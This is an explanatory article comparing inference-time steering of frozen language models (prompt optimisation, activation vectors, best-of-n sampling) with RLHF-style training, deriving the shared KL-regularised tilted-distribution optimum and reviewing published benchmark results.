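# Steering a frozen language model or training it with human feedback: two ways to optimise for a goal

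## Frozen and trained models, and the target they share

Inference-time steering and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of making a language model's output serve a chosen goal, such as answering politely or writing code that runs. Steering leaves the model unchanged and instead alters the prompt, the model's internal activity as it writes, or the choice of which output reaches the user. RLHF adjusts the model's internal numbers until outputs that score well become more likely. Developers use both, often on the same system. For a large family of methods, the two have the same mathematical optimum, but they are not interchangeable. The easiest way to see why is to work out that optimum first.

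### Models, weights and what "frozen" means

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, as Lambert (2026) describes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Repeating that step produces a completion. The probability the model gives a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. If a model gives probability 0.5 to "Yes" as the first token of its answer and 0.4 to stopping right after it, the one-word answer "Yes" has probability 0.2. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and running the model draws one answer from that distribution.

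The weights are the numbers, billions of them or more, that determine these probabilities. Developers first set them by training the model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It consists of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores. The chat assistants that most people know are post-trained models.

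A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while someone steers it. It may already have been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the literature is loose about this distinction. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) presents a steering method that samples from what it calls the base model, but its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, which had both already learned to follow instructions. A true base model might respond quite differently to the same procedure, so it is worth checking whether the model behind any "frozen" result had already been fine-tuned.

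### Where the score comes from

Optimising for a goal requires a measure of how well an answer meets it. For goals like helpfulness, nobody can write that measure as a program, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. Human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, to link those choices to a score r: the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Under this model, people prefer A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than B, and about 95% of the time if it scores three points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the predicted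 choices unchanged.

A program can check other goals automatically. It can run unit tests on code, or compare the final line of a solution with the known answer, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks, and describes it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. By 2025 it was a leading post-training method for mathematics and code, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The score in RLVR doesn't include human preferences, but RLVR and RLHF both adjust a model's weights to raise a score, and the term "RLHF-style" training covers both. The same reward model or unit tests can also guide a frozen model by ranking or filtering its drafts.

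### The penalty for moving away

RLHF does not usually maximise the score alone. It also charges the new model for departing from the old one, and it measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) for the probability under some changed model. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. As a yardstick, moving all the probability onto an answer that the original model gave one time in twenty costs log 20, or about 3 nats. The measure is lopsided: swapping π and π₀ generally gives a different number.

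The objective is then

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β is an exchange rate. It sets how many points of reward justify one nat of departure.

What π₀ stands for depends on the pipeline. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard RLHF order as supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. In that pipeline, the model that anchors the penalty has already been fine-tuned. The algebra is identical for a true base model, and it is simplest to picture π₀ as one. But a comparison between steering and training is only clean if both start from the same π₀. Comparing a steered base model with a finished chat assistant mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the instruction training that only the assistant received.

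### The tilted distribution

Which π makes J as large as possible? The answer has a closed form, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Define a new distribution by multiplying the original probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log π⋆(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Now put this expression for r(y) into J. The terms in log π₀ cancel, and what remains is

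J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆, the tilted distribution, is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other π is lower by exactly β times the divergence of π from π⋆.

The result is older than modern chatbots. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies it to agents whose weights the user cannot access, traces it to earlier work on control as inference and notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard technique in statistics. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, use the same identity to link the two approaches. In their account, the original model and the score together define one target, which samplers reach through computation on each input and fine-tuning fits into the weights in advance.

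A small case makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and set β = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z = 3.428, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.75 to 1.76, with a KL divergence of 0.53 nats from the base model. C ends up as the most likely answer, even though D has the highest reward. D scores one point more than C, which multiplies its odds against C by about 2.72, but the base model gave C three times as often.

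The objective is 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23 at the tilted distribution, compared with 0.75 for the unchanged base model. Always giving D earns the full reward of 3 but diverges from the base model by almost exactly 3 nats. With β = 1, its net value is therefore close to zero, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged. The tilted distribution depends heavily on β. D gets 65% of the probability with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

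The target is even simpler when the reward is a pass-or-fail check. Suppose C and D pass and A and B fail. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of A and B fall to zero, while C and D keep their old proportions, at 0.75 and 0.25. Dai and Du describe this target as the generator conditioned on being correct. The optimum therefore still depends on the base model's probabilities. An answer with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however good it is, and a very rare answer needs a very large reward to become likely. To be as probable as an answer that is a billion times as common under π₀, it needs a reward about 21β points higher.

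### A prior and some evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Faria and Smith, among others, build on their interpretation. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits new evidence, and rescales the results. In this interpretation, the base model is the prior over answers, exp(r(y)/β) is how well each answer fits the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which describes what the model would write given that the answer is a good one.

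Korbak and colleagues argue for the penalty by describing what happens without it. If only expected reward counts, putting any probability on a second-best answer lowers it, so the optimal model produces only the top-scoring text, or a handful of texts if several tie. They call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect score and a search over every possible text, so it isn't caused by a bad score or by too little exploration in training. Researchers had already seen milder versions in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where maximising reward made the output less fluent and more repetitive.

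Collapse onto the best answer may not be a failure. Somebody who wants a document translated, for example, wants one good translation. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for this view, but reply that a full distribution lets one measure how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often worse than the result of pooling many samples. This reply works well for a question-answering system. It is weaker for an agent that must choose the best action, since variety is worth little there for its own sake. If variety does matter, one could also reward it directly.

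A stronger reason for the penalty, which applies even if the user has no interest in variety, is that the score is only an estimate. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one early RLHF project and 72% in another, so the choices used to train a reward model are noisy. Optimising a language model hard against that reward model can then produce texts that score higher than they should. Dai and Du point out that keeping the target close to π₀ limits how far the language model can exploit such errors.

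The penalty does not guarantee variety either. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the optimum for β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common. If two answers were equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the higher-reward answer more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the original model, whatever the value of β, so the optimum never makes an unusual correct answer more likely relative to a familiar one. The paper proposes adjusting the rewards of good answers so that the target spreads over all of them.

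This qualifies the 2022 argument. Korbak and colleagues are right that the penalty replaces collapse with something milder, but how much milder depends on β and the spread of rewards. So if a model gives narrow answers after RLHF-style training, the training may have approximated its target badly, or it may have approximated a narrow target well. In the second case, a perfect sampler using the same frozen model and the same β would give equally narrow answers.

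The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target distribution, which is set by π₀, the score and β, from the choice of how to sample from it. These two decisions are easy to conflate, and either can go wrong. Switching from training to sampling fixes only mistakes in how the samples are produced.

### Why a shared target does not make the approaches equal

Sampling approximates the target for one prompt at a time. In the simplest method, the frozen model writes a draft and the user keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible score, and otherwise discards it and tries again. In the four-answer case, the user always keeps D, and keeps C 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. Overall, the user keeps about one draft in six, and the kept drafts follow the tilted distribution exactly. Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n drafts, is a cruder method,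 but Jiao and colleagues prove that a softened version of it approaches the same target as n grows, provided the rewards are bounded. Sampling doesn't change the weights, so the work done on one prompt doesn't reduce the work needed for the next.

Training approximates the target with a single set of weights for all prompts, by maximising the average of J over a collection of training prompts. This is likely to give up some accuracy on individual prompts in return for good average performance, because real networks are finite and real training runs stop early. Faria and Smith argue that the trade-off is necessary, but a network flexible enough to match π⋆ on every training prompt would avoid it. Dai and Du add that, under this objective, a model that cannot match the target exactly tends to concentrate on a few of the high-probability answers and drop the rest, which makes its answers narrower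 than the target's.

The larger gap concerns prompts outside the training set. The derivation gives the optimum only for prompts included in the average. A trained model's response to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how its learning generalises, which only testing can show. The model may carry the goal over well, which would be the strongest argument for training, because nobody would need to compute a score. A sampler still has a defined target on a new prompt, but it needs a score there. Unit tests may not exist for a task that a user has just thought of. A reward model always returns a number, but it is a trained network too, so steering by its scores on unfamiliar text replaces uncertainty about how the language model generalises with uncertainty about how the reward model does.

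Some methods on each side do not aim at π⋆. A prompt such as "answer politely", or a vector added to the model's internal activations, shifts the distribution over answers, but there is no reason to expect the result to be the original distribution tilted by any particular reward. Methods that adjust each token by a score also miss π⋆, because they only approximate the right adjustment. That adjustment depends on a sum over the rewards of all possible continuations, which Chittepu and colleagues note is intractable.

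For training, the derivation requires the KL term to have the new model first and the old one second. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, may instead estimate the term with the old model first, which would make the optimum a different distribution. In the four-answer example with β = 1, D's probability would be about 0.56 instead of 0.29.

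For an agent, y can be a whole sequence of actions and their results. Tilting by reward then also raises the probability of lucky results, as Dai and Du explain for planning in general. An agent can't control chance, so it can't produce the tilted distribution over sequences in an environment that involves chance. The equivalence therefore holds for agents only when their environment responds predictably.

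Dai and Du acknowledge that their framework explains how methods relate but not which works better, and that two methods that fit the same target can behave very differently in practice. Anyone choosing between steering and training therefore has to answer three questions by experiment. The first is what each approach keeps of the base model, including its range of answers and the abilities that no score measured. The second is how much computation each approach needs, which for training falls mostly before deployment and for steering is needed for every answer. The third is whether the resulting system pursues the goal robustly, including on untested prompts and in cases where the score doesn't reflect the goal.

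## Steering with prompts and internal activations

The simplest intervention is to change the text that the model reads. This is easy to undo and works even when the user can reach the model only through a paid interface. Adding a vector to the model's internal activations is harder because it requires a copy of the weights, though it doesn't change them. Most of these methods have no explicit target like the tilted distribution, so one can judge them only by their results.

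### Making a base model act as an assistant

A base model often continues a question instead of answering it. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showed that a prompt can correct much of this behaviour. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a helpful and honest assistant and three sample exchanges before every question. Each sample answer opens by engaging with the question, lists the main points and closes with a friendly summary. One responds to somebody who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, which shows the model how to decline and still be useful. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse the result.

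The idea came from comparing base and tuned models. Lin and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write answers, and at each position they checked how the base version ranked the chat model's token. It was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in style and refusals, with words like "However" and "Thank". These figures probably overstate how similar the two models are. At each position, the base model was given everything the chat model had already written, so it could not drift towards a different answer. A few tokens can also determine a whole answer, since the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun.

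Still, the prompt did well on the 1,000 instructions that Lin and colleagues assembled. Other language models graded the answers out of 5. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF.

This near-parity did not hold when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with stronger models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, which asks a question and a follow-up and grades both answers out of 10. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, while the tuned version scored 8.74. For GPT-4, the scores were 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the shortfall came from the follow-ups, where the GPT-4 base model dropped to 5.04 from 7.96 on first questions,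 while the tuned model held steady. One cause is that URIAL's sample exchanges contain no follow-ups. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from the sampling settings in the original experiments, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With these settings, the base version of a later Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and only 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well under every setting they tried, so tuning also makes a model more robust to poorly chosen sampling settings.

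Adding examples to the prompt helped up to somewhere between 10 and 30, after which the gains levelled off. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of high-quality examples either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data, the two did about equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. So a prompt can make a model sound like an assistant, but it is a poor replacement for the large amount of data used to train a commercial chat model. A post-trained model is normally a better starting point for an assistant, and most of the experiments below use one.

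### Using scored attempts to improve the text

Writing a prompt by hand doesn't involve a score, but two recent methods run a frozen model on practice problems, score its attempts and have a language model rewrite the prompt based on those scores.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat prompt writing as a kind of evolution. They split the practice problems into one set for feedback and another for selection, and start with a pool containing only the original prompt. Each round then goes as follows:

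1. Pick a prompt from the pool. A prompt is eligible if it holds the best score on at least one selection problem and no other prompt dominates it. The more problems it leads on, the more likely the algorithm is to pick it.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a few feedback problems, and record its reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the grader, such as a compiler error.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the records and the scores, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
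4. Run the new prompt on the same few problems. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the selection set. Otherwise, discard it.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection set. Over four tasks, GEPA's first-step rule for choosing which prompt to refine gained 12 points, while always refining the best prompt so far gained 6. The rule can help because a prompt that is mediocre overall may contain a trick that the best one lacks.

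Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a post-trained model. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Original prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts in GEPA run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
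| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's efficiency likely comes from learning more from each attempt. GRPO gets a single number from a failed attempt, while GEPA gets a transcript and perhaps an error message, which a language model can already read. Agrawal and colleagues claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, but that figure counts only the 678 attempts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt. The full run took 3,593 attempts, which is still only 15% of GRPO's budget.

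The advantage of prompts in the table may not hold in general. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench after 24,000 attempts, and this weak result may reflect the set-up as much as the algorithm. The main runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result with full fine-tuning.

The tasks also differ in how much there is to explain. In HotpotQA, the model must write a second search query after reading the results of the first, and the original prompt only named the inputs and the output. The prompt that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini explains that the second query should find documents the first search missed. It gives an example where the first search returns the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region. Reinforcement learning has to learn all of this from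 scores. On AIME, where the task is obvious and the reasoning is hard, GRPO did better.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of GRPO's structure. The model attempts each practice problem several times, and a grader scores the attempts. The same frozen model then summarises each attempt, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson in plain language, which replaces the weight update that ordinary GRPO would compute from the scores. It does this only for problems with both good and bad attempts, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. The model then adds, deletes or rewrites entries in a running list of lessons, which is included in the prompt for the next round.

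For mathematics, the procedure ran for three rounds, with five attempts at each of 100 problems per round, and cost about $18. It raised the scores of the post-trained model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which had a tool for running code, from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any problems did not help. With one attempt per problem instead of five, the scores were 80.4% and 69.3%, so most of the gain came from comparing attempts.

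*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* includes no GRPO run on the same model. It compares the steered DeepSeek model with much smaller models trained by reinforcement learning. One of these, ReTool, cost about $10,000 to train and scored 67.0% on AIME 2024. But DeepSeek scored 80.0% before it had any lessons, so this comparison mostly shows that DeepSeek is a stronger model. Comparing models that started from similar scores is more informative. ReTool's training raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 29.6% to 67.0%, while written lessons raised Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning turned off, from 29.1% to 33.5%. These are different models and ReTool used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from GRPO, but the gain from training was far larger, at about 37 points compared with about 4.

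There is less evidence on web search. DeepSeek improved from 63.2% to 67.8% on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites. On a sample of 51 of its questions, the smaller QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of one question. Still, there is good reason to expect weaker models to benefit less. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that written rules help only as far as the model can read and apply them, so its method uses each batch of attempts both to revise the rules and to update the weights.

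A prompt can move a frozen model's output distribution a long way. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* suggests that freezing the weights keeps the output close to the original model's, and likens the frozen model to GRPO's KL penalty, but the analogy is loose. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by running GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that stated the task correctly but made the model fail. The winning prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with ordinary instructions. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its responses with the literal placeholder for the answer.

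### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token and its context as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activation. Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it to the activation. Activation steering adds one more term to this sum.

The standard recipe starts with two sets of text that differ in the property of interest, such as formal and casual answers to the same questions. Run both sets through the frozen model and record the activations at one layer. Then average each set and subtract:

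v = (mean activation on formal text) − (mean activation on casual text).

Whatever the two sets have in common roughly cancels, so v points from casual towards formal. While the model generates text, practitioners replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv for every token, where α sets the strength. No theory gives the right α, so they try several values, and often several layers.

Steering has no noticeable effect if α is too small, and the text stops making sense if α is too large. The activation h carries everything the model needs to continue the text, including the subject, the grammar and what the user asked. Later layers usually rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so adding a large vector αv shrinks the original content. For example, if h has length 10 and v has length 1 at right angles to h, the original content keeps 89% of its usual strength after rescaling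 when α = 5, but only 32% when α = 30. The added vector is also the same for every token, whether or not the property belongs there, and each strange token becomes part of the context for the next one.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models include each one in answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is 0 if any grade is 0. As α rose, the grade for addressing the request fell steadily for every steering method. At earlier layers, the grade for containing the concept eventually fell too.

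Wu and colleagues chose the best α for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. Even with that tuning, the difference-of-means vector averaged 0.239. The strongest vector method, which learns its direction by training on 72 example answers per concept, reached 0.543. LoRA fine-tuning on the same answers scored 0.615, and the best fine-tuning method scored 0.741. A prompt that asked for the concept scored 0.894. Prompting also gained the most from a larger model, rising from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one.

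This is strong evidence for trying a prompt before a vector, at least when the goal is easy to put into words and the model has already learned to follow instructions. It does not show what would happen with a base model, which might ignore the request. The fine-tuning in this comparison was supervised, so the benchmark does not show how vectors compare with RLHF. Mentioning a bridge is also a much simpler goal than being helpful.

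Sparse autoencoders did worse still, at 0.165. These are separate networks that break activations down into many features, each of which supplies a direction to add. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was an unfair test of these autoencoders. By using labelled examples to choose and name the features, they greatly improved the score, bringing it close to that of LoRA, which had scored below prompting.

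### Vectors that imitate a training step

Difference-of-means vectors have another weakness: nothing in the recipe checks that adding v makes the desired answers more likely. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, start from that requirement. They ask how the activations would change if the model took one training step on a few examples, and then add that change directly. In symbols, the vector for a prompt x is

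Δz(x) = z(x; θ − ηg) − z(x; θ).

Here z is the activation at the chosen layer, θ is the model's weights, g is the average gradient (the direction of weight change that would make the examples less likely) and η is the step size.

Doing this exactly for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so COLD-Steer has two approximations. The first, which needs less computation, works out which change to the activation would make the desired answer more likely for each example. It then adds the average of these changes to the activation for every prompt. The second runs each prompt twice, once with the original weights and once with a copy moved very slightly along the gradient, and scales up the difference between the two activations. This produces a different vector for each prompt, which a difference of means cannot do. However, the second pass adds computation, and the method needs enough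 memory to store a gradient as large as the model.

Sharma and Trivedi report up to 95% steering effectiveness with a fiftieth as many examples as the best competing method. They say earlier methods needed between 250 and 1,000 examples to learn a behaviour well. If the result holds up, it makes vectors practical for someone with only a handful of examples. But they did not run AxBench, so it is unclear whether the new vectors narrow the gap with prompting.

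### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also find the vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) add one vector to the output of every layer. Each vector starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. They then train only these vectors, using ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so this means training 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the size of the model.

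This method falls between steering and training. The original weights stay frozen, and the learned vectors fit in a tiny file that one can add or remove. But finding the vectors takes the same cycle of attempts, scores and gradients as training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on other problems from the same set.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
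|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (post-trained) | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors recover most of the gain in every row and beat full training in the first. Sinii and colleagues attribute such cases to the regularising effect of changing so few numbers. For the other two base models, the vectors fall about 5 points short of full training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they matched full training for the instruction-tuned Llama and fell 5 to 7 points short for the three base models. LoRA closed much of that gap. Its correction can depend on the input, while a fixed vector adds the same values at every token.

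Sinii and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the models could already reason, though they acknowledge that this assumes a vector can only amplify abilities a model already has. Some of the gain may simply come from better formatting. The grader accepted only answers inside a particular formatting command, so a base model could solve a problem and still score zero. This probably explains part of why an 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.8%.

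In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined what the vectors do by training one at a time in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full reinforcement learning. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding that word to the end of every prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This implies that the word alone recovers more than a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker for the instruction-tuned Llama, where the favoured opening was "Step". Vectors at other layers had less trivial effects, and no single vector matched a full set when the model sampled its answers in the usual way.

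Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) show the limits of fixed vectors most clearly in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They used reinforcement learning to further train post-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, then fitted vectors to make the frozen originals imitate the trained versions. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included mathematics, science questions and code. Vectors near the output did worse, but letting their strength vary from token to token recovered much of the loss. When the model to imitate was very different from the frozen one, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then vectors. Fixed vectors therefore seem to suffice when reinforcement learning has made a small, uniform change, and to fail when the right correction depends on the context. The method does not reduce the training needed, because it requires the trained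 model first.

Fitting vectors to imitate a trained model may also understate what vectors can do. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, found that vectors fitted this way recovered only part of the trained model's gain, while vectors trained directly on the reward exceeded the full gain. This result may not carry over to language models, and in the table above it mostly does not.

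A trained vector also works less well on models other than the one it was trained on. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse than it was with no vectors. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction for cognitive biases worked on an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason. Prompts can transfer even between models from different companies. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had evolved for Qwen3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, and its average score rose by 9 points.

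## Sampling several answers and scoring them

Prompts and vectors change what a frozen model is likely to write. Another way to steer is to let the model write several answers as usual, then use a score to choose which one the user sees. This kind of steering is the easiest to compare directly with RLHF-style training because both can use the same score.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n scores n independent drafts and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities, so it works through an ordinary paid interface.

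Its output distribution is easy to calculate. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the four-answer example from earlier, a single draft is A with probability 0.5. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four drafts are A, which has probability 0.5⁴. It returns B if every draft is A or B and at least one is B, which has probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴.

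| Answer | Reward | Base probability | Best-of-4 | Tilted distribution (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.347 | 0.238 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.323 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.293 |

Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.71 and a KL divergence of 0.57 nats from the base model. The tilted distribution has a slightly higher expected reward, 1.76, and a slightly lower divergence, 0.53 nats. Best-of-4 is good at avoiding the worst answer, but it returns the best answer, D, less often than the tilted distribution does, because it can return D only if D is among the four drafts.

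Two general formulas follow if the model has a great many possible answers, each unlikely and each with a different score. Describe a draft by its percentile u, the share of the model's own answers that score below it. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The KL divergence from the frozen model is therefore

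ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The win rate is the chance that the best of n drafts beats a fresh single draft. It equals n/(n + 1), because the fresh draft has one chance in n + 1 of being the best of all n + 1 drafts. Best-of-4 moves 0.64 nats from the frozen model and wins 80% of the time, while best-of-64 moves 3.17 nats and wins 98.5% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win-rate formula, n/(n + 1), is also an upper bound, because ties lower the win rate. In the four-answer example, counting a tie as half a win, best-of-4 wins 78% of the time, compared with the formula's 80%. The formula also assumes that the judge uses the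 same score that selected the answer. If a reward model selects and a person judges, the actual win rate may be far below n/(n + 1).

Another method is to keep drawing answers until one reaches a set score. In the four-answer example, reaching a reward of at least 2 takes five answers on average. The expected reward is 2.25, compared with 1.87 for best-of-5, but the divergence from the original model is 1.61 nats instead of 0.74. Beirami and colleagues find that this trade-off holds in general. A threshold gets more reward for the same amount of computation, while best-of-n gets a higher win rate for the same divergence.

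### Best-of-n as RLHF with a different reward

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place best-of-n and RLHF in one family. Under the same assumption of many distinct answers, best-of-n gives an answer y the probability density

n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π₀(y),

where Q(y) is the percentile of y's score among the frozen model's answers to that prompt. Since Qⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) · ln Q), this is exactly the tilted distribution with ln Q as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). In other words, best-of-n reaches the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF for a reward that ranks answers in the same order but changes the gaps between them.

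Unlike best-of-4, the tilted distribution depends on how far apart the rewards are. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, the tilted distribution would put almost all its probability on D, while best-of-4 would behave exactly as before. Ignoring the gaps is useful when a reward model occasionally gives an absurdly high score, but it is a drawback when the gaps reflect real differences, for example if one answer is slightly clumsy and another is dangerous. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong objective when rewards have a meaningful scale.

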